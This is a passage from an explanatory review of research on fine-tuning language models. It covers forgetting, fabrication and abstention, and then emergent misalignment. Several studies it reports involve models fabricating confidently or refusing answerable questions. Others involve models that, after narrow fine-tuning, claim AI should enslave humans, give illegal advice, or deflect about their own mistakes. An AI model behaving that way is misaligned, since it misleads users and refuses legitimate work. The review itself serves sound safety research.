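Comparing only place names with computer identifiers is crude, so Kaplan and colleagues added two intermediate conditions by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like key with pieces of identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of key was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. They then trained on 10,000 facts for each kind of key.

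| Kind of key | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The losses rise in the same order as the similarities, so the researchers could have used similarity to rank the four datasets by loss before training on any of them.

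The model's representations of real places shifted by about 5% during the first pass of training in every condition, apparently because the model was learning the question format. With identifiers, the shift stayed at about that level, but with name-like keys it grew to about 11%. Self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities, kept the shift near 5% even with name-like keys and prevented most of the forgetting.

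These results make it unlikely that forgetting comes from a habit of guessing that affects every question equally. The model forgot very little when trained on the identifier facts, even though they were just as unknown as the others and the training rewarded answering just as much. A narrower habit could still fit the results. The model might learn to guess only about things that look like place names, and this habit could weaken gradually as the keys looked less like names.

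Kaplan and colleagues, like Gekhman and colleagues, measured only lost facts, so their results leave open whether the training also teaches the model to fabricate. A model that always answers can still correctly place Milan in Italy. To detect fabrication, researchers have to ask questions the model never could answer and see whether it abstains. Even the model trained on a million identifiers, which kept almost all of its old knowledge, might have become more likely to invent a country for an unfamiliar town.

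### How similar facts interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory, a device that returns an answer when given a key. The key for Milan is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the city inside the model, and another vector represents the answer, Italy. The memory is the sum of all such pairings:

W = Σ_x u_answer(x) k_xᵀ

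Here k_x is the key for subject x and u_answer(x) is the vector for its answer. To look up a subject, the model computes a score for each possible answer y,

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

and gives the answer with the highest score. If all keys were at right angles to one another, each lookup would retrieve only its own pairing. In practice keys overlap, so every lookup also picks up a little of the other pairings.

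Fine-tuning on a new fact adds another pairing to the same memory. For a new subject j with answer a, one training step changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

change = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, ū is the average answer vector weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets measure how much two vectors point in the same direction. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" also raises the score for Greece as the location of Milan, because the keys of Bergadena and Milan overlap. Training on "Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece" moves the model towards Greece just as strongly for that name, but barely changes the score for Milan.

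A single push rarely changes an answer. After M new facts, the pushes accumulate as

S_h = M × (mean squared overlap between the new keys and k_h)

and the chance of forgetting the old fact is roughly

P(forget h) ≈ g( m_h / (η √(S_h / d)) )

where m_h is the lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and g is a function that decreases as its input grows. If a developer trains on four times as many new facts with the same overlap, S_h quadruples and its square root doubles. An old fact then needs twice the lead to be equally safe. Doubling the overlap has the same effect as quadrupling the number of facts. The formula also fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts, which presumably have a smaller lead to begin with.

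The derivation simplifies by assuming that the keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, although the same researchers measured them moving. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, although their experiments reuse the same countries many times. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, but not how much more.

The formula does not even rank the datasets correctly if the measured similarities are used as the overlap. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give S_h a value of about 200,000 or more, while ten thousand name-like keys cannot bring it above 10,000, even if every one overlapped perfectly with Milan. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. This is probably because all of a model's representations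 have something in common, which makes unrelated words look fairly similar. The overlap that matters for identifiers would then be much closer to zero than 0.45. The formula is a reasonable account of why similarity matters, but nobody could yet use it to calculate the damage from a given dataset.

### Overconfidence about new subjects

Experiments on a much smaller model show that learning, overconfidence and forgetting can be closely linked. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. Because they knew exactly what the training text contained, they could compare the model with an ideal one that predicts birthplaces from how common each one is, without information about any individual.

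A well-calibrated model should spread its probability over the possible birthplaces of a person it has never encountered. The model did this early in training, but as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people outside the training set. It remained less confident about them than about people it had learned about, so some internal signal of ignorance survived. This happened before any fine-tuning, which supports the view that SFT starts from a model that already guesses.

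Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Its performance on the original population collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop. Training on people the model had rarely encountered did not cause this collapse, and it raised accuracy on a large group of them from about 50% to nearly 70%. PaLM 2-S benefited similarly from MaybeKnown examples.

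Gekhman and colleagues found the opposite timing. PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions at early stopping, even when its training set contained only Unknown examples. Differences in model size and training settings may explain the contrast. It may also be because the small model knew only biographies of invented people, so every new person closely resembled the old ones. On Kaplan and colleagues' account, interference should be worst in that case. No experiment has yet varied these factors separately, so early stopping may not be equally safe for every model and dataset.

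### Attention and shared wording

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers draw information from other tokens in the text, which lets the model pick out the name in a question, for instance. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and earlier research found that they work much like a lookup table of facts. Researchers disagree about which type of layer accounts for the forgetting.

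Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, point to attention as the cause. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 and tested it on the other half. When they replaced the training facts for one attribute with facts about the 1,000 people the model had never encountered, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years. Accuracy on the other attributes changed little, but accuracy on real-world questions fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%, depending on which attribute's facts were replaced.

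Larger models also lost accuracy, with Qwen2.5-32B losing on average 74% of its accuracy on the affected attribute after a single pass through the data. Part of the drop probably comes from less practice on known facts, because each unknown fact replaced a known one. The replacement experiment does not separate this effect from damage caused by the unknown facts themselves. Gekhman and colleagues designed their comparison, which removes the Unknown examples, to do that.

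Dang and colleagues also found that a few unknown facts do much more damage when they are the only training examples for their attribute, though the same caution applies. Accuracy declined slowly while the training set still included some known facts about the attribute, and steeply when it included none. Known examples may protect facts the model had already learned, or the model may need such examples to learn how to answer that type of question.

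Dang and colleagues looked for a mechanism by measuring how much the model attended to the person's name as it began to answer. As the share of unknown facts rose, both attention to the name and accuracy fell. They suggest that the model comes to rely on the other words in the question instead.

They also tested whether the change in attention causes the forgetting, by adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values. The penalty substantially reduced the accuracy losses on the affected attribute and on real-world questions, which is evidence that the change in attention contributes to the forgetting. But on the real-world questions, attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it, even as accuracy improved, so attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

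Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns changed very little while their small model was forgetting. They also reproduced the main results in a simple network with no attention layers, so they attribute the forgetting to changes in the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues found similar evidence in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where training only the feed-forward layers caused about as much forgetting as training the whole network (final accuracies were 78.2% and 78.0%). Both findings could be consistent with Dang and colleagues' measurements, because attention layers work on the output of the feed-forward layers below them. A change in the stored facts could shift attention even if the attention weights stayed the same.

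Dang and colleagues also examined how the damage spreads from one task to another. They trained a model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number, and tested it on rewritten versions about people it knew. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on average when a rewrite kept most of the words but changed the meaning (by asking about an even number, for example), compared with only 6.7% when it kept the meaning but used different words. The damage evidently spreads more through shared wording than through shared meaning.

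Shared wording alone does not cause much damage, however. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, questions about identifiers and real places were worded identically apart from the key, and the model still forgot very little. The new names in Dang and colleagues' dataset, by contrast, followed the same pattern as the old ones. Damage seems to be greatest when a new question resembles an old one in both subject and wording, as it normally does when a developer adds new facts on a familiar topic.

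### Are the facts erased?

Some of the lost facts are evidently still in the weights. Dang and colleagues trained a model mostly on unknown facts but ended with a batch of known ones, which made up a fifth of the data. The model's accuracy on the test questions came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. None of the test facts appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the final batch could not have taught them again and must have restored the model's ability to recall them.

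Zucchet and colleagues saw a weaker sign of the same thing. In some of their runs, the model's performance on the people it had learned about earlier partly recovered after the initial drop, although it received no further training on them. Neither result shows that every lost fact is recoverable. Kaplan and colleagues did not try to restore the 39 points their model lost after learning a million name-like places, and adding that many entries to the same memory may have permanently erased some of the old ones.

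## Does training on unknown facts teach the model to answer when it does not know?

Kang and colleagues tested for fabrication instead of forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, varied only the training answers to questions the model did not know, and counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers.

### A blind guess for unfamiliar questions

Their hypothesis starts from how training lowers the loss. When a question is familiar, the base model already associates it with the right answer, and a small adjustment makes that answer more likely. An unfamiliar question gives the model little to build on, so it learns the particular answer slowly. In the meantime it can lower the loss by learning what sort of response unfamiliar questions usually get. Kang and colleagues call the best such response an intelligent "blind guess":

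P_unf(y) = argmin_P(y) Σ_(x_i, s_i) ∈ D_unf L(P(y), s_i)

D_unf is the set of unfamiliar training examples, x_i is a prompt, s_i is its target answer, and L is the loss. P(y) is a distribution over responses that is the same for every prompt. The hypothesis is that the model learns this distribution during fine-tuning and defaults to it when a later prompt is unfamiliar.

In SFT, the distribution with the lowest loss matches how often each answer occurs. If half of the unfamiliar examples have the answer B and half have C, the blind guess is 50% B and 50% C. A model that guesses this way has learned none of the facts, but its average loss is 0.69, half the 1.39 of a model that gives all four letters equal probability.

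Gao's perfect imitator also guesses, but it uses any information it has about the particular question, such as that Manchester is a likelier place for a first gig than Leeds. The model falls back on the blind guess when it has no such information. Taken literally, the formula is too crude for open questions, because a model that did not use the prompt would sometimes answer a "who" question with the name of a river. The formula is easier to test on multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers are always the same four letters.

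### Changing only the unfamiliar examples

Kang and colleagues ran that test on MMLU. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%, and they made half of the training examples unfamiliar. In one training set, the answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, this was true only for familiar questions, and the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C.

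On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread answers moved towards 25% for each letter. The other model moved towards 50% B and 50% C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

They then used TriviaQA to test whether the same mechanism could produce abstention. A question was unfamiliar if the base model got more than six of 12 attempts wrong. They compared three ways of labelling the training questions:

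| Training labels | Behaviour as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed without regard to familiarity | Abstention does not follow familiarity |

Wee and Baghdadi's experiment left open whether a model abstains more simply because its training data contains more abstentions. The scattered labels control for this, because both datasets with "I don't know" labels had the same number of them. Only the model whose labels matched what it did not know learned to abstain on the right questions. This also fits Gao's prediction that a model trained on other people's "I don't know" answers will copy how often they abstain without learning when to abstain.

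Nothing in the prompts marked a question as unfamiliar, so the models must have relied on some other cue. It may have been an internal signal of ignorance or a surface feature of the question. Unfamiliar MMLU questions probably cluster in hard subjects, and unfamiliar trivia questions tend to contain obscure names. A model could do well on this test by associating certain topics with "I don't know", but that rule might fail on other kinds of question.

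A similar fallback appears in longer answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model to write biographies and plot summaries of films and books, using opening sentences from Wikipedia. The plot model described *The Hobbit* correctly, but when asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, it wrote about a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. As the titles became more obscure, its answers stayed about as detailed, but more of the details were false. On average, 47% of the claims in the biographies and 45% of those in the plot summaries were true.

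These experiments show that the labels on unfamiliar examples control how the model responds to unfamiliar questions. But they included no model trained only on familiar examples, so they don't show whether ordinary unfamiliar examples make the model guess more than it otherwise would. The base model already guesses before SFT, so a model trained only on familiar examples might have guessed just as often.

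### When guessing pays

The same applies in RL, where the blind guess is the response that earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues added a fifth option, E, to MMLU questions for declining to answer. Both of their reward schemes gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. One scheme also deducted 3 points for abstaining, while the other deducted none.

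For a model that has no idea which of the four letters is right, the expected reward from answering is

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

The expected score from guessing is between −3 and 0, so the model should guess when abstaining scores −3 and abstain when abstaining scores 0. The trained models did this more often as the questions became less familiar. The same pattern appeared on TriviaQA.

When abstaining costs nothing, a model that is right with probability p should answer only if

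2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.6

A model that has narrowed the options to two letters has p = 0.5 and would lose half a point on average by answering, so it should abstain despite its useful partial knowledge. The 60% threshold matches the rule Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, in which a penalty of 1.5 times the reward corresponds to t = 0.6. If abstaining is penalized as much as an error, the threshold drops to zero and the model should always answer.

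Before RL, the researchers fine-tuned the MMLU model to choose E half the time and the TriviaQA model to say "I don't know" 40% of the time. This dealt with Goldberg's concern that RL cannot reward an answer the model never gives. The experiment therefore tests which habit RL strengthens, not whether RL could produce abstention without that fine-tuning.

Newer models show similar effects, with some drawbacks. *KARL* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 19,200 factual questions. A three-way reward, which scores abstentions separately from right and wrong answers, raised abstention but substantially lowered accuracy. With a two-way reward, the models never abstained on the reasoning tests. *KARL* also describes an "abstention trap" early in training, in which the model stops receiving a learning signal.

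Reward models, which score answers for RL, have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When the unfamiliar examples in training were all correct, the model scored unfamiliar answers highly whether they were true or false, and when those examples were all incorrect, it scored unfamiliar answers low. A model that scores all unfamiliar answers highly would reward fabrication, so the researchers built deliberately conservative reward models.

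### Varying the share of known claims

Becker and colleagues made the missing comparison, using ordinary conversations instead of quiz questions. They took the OASST1 answers, which they had already split into claims, and produced three versions for Qwen3-4B. The base model could recall all of the factual and procedural claims in the first version, half in the second, and none in the third. Claims that needed no stored knowledge, such as opinions, stayed in every version.

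Each version used the same prompts and had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The researchers asked each model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages, and for descriptions of 500 entities from WildHalu, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. An automated fact-checker compared every claim with evidence from Wikipedia or a web search.

| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | Biography claims supported | WildHalu refused | WildHalu claims supported |
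|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

The models trained on unknown claims answered almost every request for a biography, although their training data contained as many refusals as that of the model that declined 214 times. This is the most direct evidence that unknown content in SFT data teaches a model to answer when it does not know.

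The number of claims per training answer also varied, because unknown claims are rarer than known ones. This variation is unlikely to explain the refusals. The model trained on known claims saw the most claims per answer, which should have led it to say more, yet it refused most often. Length could still have affected the accuracy of the models' answers. Removing every known claim may also leave some strange training text. About 80% of the claims in the original OASST1 answers are known, and the test did not include that mixture.

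Most of the change happens between 100% and 50% known claims, which the blind-guess hypothesis could explain. When ordinary answers contain only known claims, the training examples about content the model cannot recall are mainly refusals. On average, the base model knew 61% of the claims in the answers that were replaced with refusals, compared with 82% in the others. Once half the claims in every ordinary answer are unknown, the model sees far more unfamiliar examples with answers than with refusals, and adding more unknown claims changes little. The hypothesis fits the results only qualitatively, because refusals made up about 15% of the training examples but the models trained on unknown claims refused fewer than 3% of the biographies.

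Training only on known claims is not enough to make a model abstain either. Becker and colleagues also trained on a larger set of 3,165 answers restricted to known claims. The model refused 252 biographies when they added 302 refusals to this set, but only 66 when they added 100. A developer who removes unknown claims from a dataset but includes few refusals should therefore still expect the model to guess often.

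### Does the model refuse the right questions?

A model that refused half the biographies at random would fabricate less, even if it couldn't tell which ones it would get wrong. Becker and colleagues therefore compared the model that refused 252 biographies with one trained on the original OASST1 answers. The second model attempted 248 of the 252, and for 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. It was mostly right about only one of the refused people, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

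The refusals on WildHalu were less accurate. The model refused to describe 55 entities. The comparison model was mostly wrong about 31 of them but mostly right about eight, including the drug Lovenox, about which it made 21 claims that were all true.

Selective refusal also accounts for much of the improvement in accuracy. The share of supported biography claims rose from 36% with the original data to 56%. But on the 248 people whom both models described, the model trained on the original data reached about 49%. So roughly 12 of the 20 points come from skipping people the model knows little about, and about eight come from better answers about the rest. The model can still do badly when it guesses, as when it described the Pokémon Glaceon as having wings and got 15 of its 21 checkable claims wrong.

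The results are less favourable on UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with questions that have no answer. The model trained on known claims refused 66% of the questions about invented concepts, up from 44% with the original data. But the reported precision and recall imply that it also refused about 27% of the answerable questions in that part of the benchmark, up from 12%. In the part with false-premise questions, it became slightly worse overall at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Much of the change on this benchmark is therefore an increase in refusals whether or not the question has an answer.

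The models trained on 50% or 0% known claims did worse on the questions about invented concepts. They refused about as few of the unanswerable questions as models trained on the original data did, and more of their refusals were mistaken. Training on unknown claims can therefore weaken the link between not knowing an answer and refusing to give one, even when the data still contains hundreds of refusals.

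Some refusals had little to do with knowledge. When asked for a joke about a man who works at the US tax office, the model replied that it did not have enough information. Its training data contained refusals to similar requests, including one for a funny joke, so the model had evidently learned to associate refusal with a type of prompt as well as with missing facts.

### Does the model still detect its own ignorance?

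Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that a model that has started to fabricate still has its sense of what it knows but no longer acts on it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, after which it refused far fewer unanswerable questions. They then tested whether its activations still distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions.

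For this they used probes, simple classifiers like those in *Inside-Out*. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model separated the two groups well at every layer. Probes trained on the model before fine-tuning also worked on the fine-tuned version without retraining. Fine-tuning had changed the model's outputs but left this internal distinction largely in place.

The questions came from FalseQA, the part of UnknownBench whose unanswerable questions rest on a false premise. Noticing that a question about Oasis's first concert on the Moon makes no sense is different from noticing that you can't remember where the band first played. The probes may also have detected unusual combinations of words. These results are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning preserves a signal that something is wrong with a question, but weaker evidence that it preserves a signal that the model lacks the facts to answer.

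Shi and colleagues also report that honesty recovered after only 60 steps of training on examples that included "I don't know", which would suggest that the model could still detect which questions it couldn't answer and only had to relearn to say so. Their detailed results make this less convincing. They score honesty mainly with F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything scores 67%.

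On FalseQA, this kind of training raised F1 from 56.5% to 68.6%. But the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions narrowed slightly, from 23 to 21 percentage points. Across five benchmarks, the average gap grew only from 31 to 33 points. The model had mostly learned to refuse more often, which doesn't require it to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

A different intervention gives stronger evidence that at least part of the ability to refuse selectively survived fine-tuning and could be restored by a limited repair. The researchers identified the parts of the network that mattered for honesty but little for HotpotQA, returned many of them to their values before fine-tuning, and adjusted them to fit the rest of the network. This changed about a fifth of the weights and involved no further training. The average gap in refusal rates grew to 43 points, while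 accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (30.7% before and 30.3% after).

The *Inside-Out* classifiers also provide evidence of a signal specifically about missing facts, as does Zucchet and colleagues' small model, which stayed less confident about people it had never encountered. Neither experiment measured the signal before and after SFT on unknown facts, so we don't know how much of it such training destroys.

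A model can also use its confidence to decide whether to answer and still answer when that confidence is too low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the confidence of Gemma 27B predicted when it would abstain. Without instructions about how sure it should be, it tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%. That threshold would maximise its score if a correct answer earned one point and an error lost 0.63 points. When the prompt stated a threshold, the model took account of it, but gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have. The study does not identify which stage of training produced the default threshold.

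Even a perfectly preserved uncertainty signal would miss some errors. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used the probability a model assigns to its own words to decide when it should abstain. The method worked reasonably well, but the errors it missed were the ones the model made confidently. Asking a model to express uncertainty will not help when it has learned something false, because its uncertainty about that claim is low.

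### Larger models and scientific fine-tuning

The Kang, Becker and Shi studies all used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Evidence from larger models is less controlled. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compares seven scientific models of up to 70 billion parameters with the general models they were built from. In its benchmark, SciFactCheck, models write a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts and then give references to support it.

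Overall, the scientific models made fewer supported claims, gave fewer valid references and used slightly more assertive language. They also gave lower probabilities to the words they wrote. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the models the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. Gudibande and colleagues had found much the same with models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

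The individual pairs only partly support this. In the table below, "supported claims" is the average share of claims that a fact-checker could confirm, with a penalty for short answers. "Word confidence" is the typical probability of each token, derived from the reported averages. The "reference score" runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for answers that give several references that exist.

| General model and scientific version | Further pre-training before SFT? | Supported claims | Word confidence | Reference score |
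|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 7B, SciTulu | No | 63% → 63% | 85% → 80% | 0.06 → 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SciLitLLM1.5 | Yes | 65% → 60% | 89% → 84% | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, OpenScholar | No | 65% → 63% | 70% → 69% | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| Qwen3 8B, S1-Base | Yes | 67% → 61% | 91% → 87% | 0.27 → 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SciLitLLM1.5 | Yes | 67% → 60% | 89% → 90% | 0.32 → 0.28 |
| Qwen3 32B, S1-Base | Yes | 66% → 61% | 86% → 90% | 0.37 → 0.23 |
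| Tulu-2 70B, SciTulu | No | 66% → 66% | 81% → 84% | 0.30 → 0.18 |

Word confidence fell in the four model pairs with 7 or 8 billion parameters but rose in the three larger pairs, so the larger models did not combine assertive language with falling word confidence. The assertiveness of the language changed very little. The two groups differed by about 0.03 points on a six-point scale, and both Qwen2.5 models became slightly less assertive.

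The loss of supported claims is also hard to attribute to SFT. The four models whose developers continued pre-training on scientific text before SFT lost the most, five to seven points, while the models that had only SFT lost about two points or none. Nobody sorted the training claims by whether the general model already knew them, and the developers used different data and methods.

The reference score fell in every pair, and it is the most trustworthy of these measures. When people checked 115 references by hand, the automatic check was right about 90% of them, whereas the fact-checker behind the supported-claims column agreed with human judges only 61% of the time. The score falls when a model invents papers, which is clear fabrication, but it also falls when a model gives fewer references. SciTulu 70B listed 2.1 references per answer, compared with 5.1 for its general counterpart. S1-Base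 32B gave no references for 304 of the 2,500 concepts, while its counterpart gave none for three. For those two models, part of the drop may reflect omitted references rather than invented ones.

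## How can narrow training data change behaviour in unrelated areas?

The effects described so far concern facts, which models forget, guess at or make up. Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the fine-tuning data never mentions. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to ordinary questions, can make a model broadly harmful or dishonest, an effect called emergent misalignment.

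### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 experiment that started this line of research, along with later work. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests. But its replies to harmless questions also included claims that AI should enslave humans, illegal advice and praise for Nazi ideology.

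The researchers measured this with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish would not count. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

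The 20% figure overstates how often the model misbehaves in general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because they had already produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

A control model trained in the same way on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. An assistant appears to be harming the user if it adds a flaw to their program without telling them, but it is being helpful if they asked for the flaw.

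"Emergent Misalignment" compared a model fine-tuned on insecure code with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The second model complied with such requests but did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code model usually still refused explicit harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from a loss of refusals.

The training data doesn't have to contain anything harmful by itself. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. Its continuations often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The researchers then removed the instruction and trained another copy of GPT-4o on the sequences. The trained model gave misaligned answers, most often when the test questions were phrased like the training prompts. Models trained on number sequences from an ordinary GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment.

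Format had a similar effect on the insecure-code models. Asking for answers inside a Python template increased misalignment in all of them, including some that had seemed unaffected. A test in the wrong format can therefore miss the misalignment.

### Wrong advice on ordinary subjects

Insecure code is an unusual kind of training data, so Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried more common subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one.

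Fine-tuning on wrong answers caused misalignment in every domain, while fine-tuning on the correct answers caused none. The wrong answers caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and obvious errors had nearly the same effect as subtle ones. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Wrong answers about mathematics had much the same effect as wrong answers about health, so the answers apparently do not have to be dangerous to cause misalignment.

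Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in programming it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure code. They tested only some proportions, so the real thresholds may be lower. These percentages can't be compared directly with the fifth of OASST1 claims that a model does not know, because many of those claims are true, while GPT-4o wrote the bad advice to be wrong.

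Narrow training can make a model misaligned even without text written by a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues tested this because a model told to write bad answers may leave other traces of a bad character in the text, which the fine-tuned model then copies. They used reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its own answers and received only a score. The score was higher for inaccurate answers, and o3-mini became misaligned.

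Results with human-written data are less clear. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on such data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, paired with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Since the upvoted answers were presumably good, some of the misalignment researchers measure may come from fine-tuning on a new kind of text and have little to do with bad content.

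The misalignment is often easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after training on insecure code and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. They estimate that full recovery takes about 200 examples. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Good examples from another domain seem to reduce the wider misalignment more than the bad behaviour that the model was first trained on. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to the original model's level after 180 steps.

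*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results, because it shows that a misaligned model's quick recovery can depend on something as superficial as the length of the answers. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once, but the researchers found that this was largely because the good answers differed in length from the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make a model misaligned and then aligned again. The mismatch was in answers generated for that study, so it does not refute Wang and colleagues' result.

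### What a persona vector is

Much of the work on why the behaviour spreads uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits. Researchers find one by prompting a model to show a trait and then its opposite, and comparing the activations.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, derived a direction for honesty from 50 scenarios. In each, the opening instructions gave Llama-3.3-70B a role and a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw while reviewing code. A user then asked about it. The instructions came in two versions, identical except for a final line telling the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers had the model answer under both and averaged its activations at one layer over the words of each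 answer. The simplest way to get a direction from these averages is to subtract:

v = mean(h | truthful) − mean(h | deflecting)

Here h is the averaged activation for one answer. Herbster and colleagues instead trained a classifier to find the direction, but the direction it found was almost the same as that of this difference.

The direction can be used to measure the trait or to change it. To measure it, researchers calculate how far an activation extends along v, which lets them compare models before and after training or screen a dataset. To change it, they add a multiple of v while the model is writing:

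h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards honesty, and a negative α pushes it away. This is called steering, and it does not change the model's weights.

The truthful and deflecting answers differ in content, so a direction found by comparing them may partly reflect wording. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids this by having the model write one answer under neutral instructions and then read it twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Since the answer is identical both times, any difference in its activations comes from what the model has been told about the speaker. Nadaf collects many such differences and keeps the four directions that account for most of them. Together, these directions define a small subspace of the 5,120 dimensions at each layer, instead of a single vector.

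Nadaf extracted subspaces for four unrelated domains, including code and sports, from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. The model evidently represents a reckless speaker in a similar way whatever the subject.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar result without choosing a trait beforehand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment. They selected the 1,000 components, out of 2.1 million, that had become most active after harmful fine-tuning, and steered GPT-4o with each. They called the most effective one the "toxic persona". It is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment,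 and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

### Why the behaviour spreads

There are at least three explanations for why training on one subject changes answers on others.

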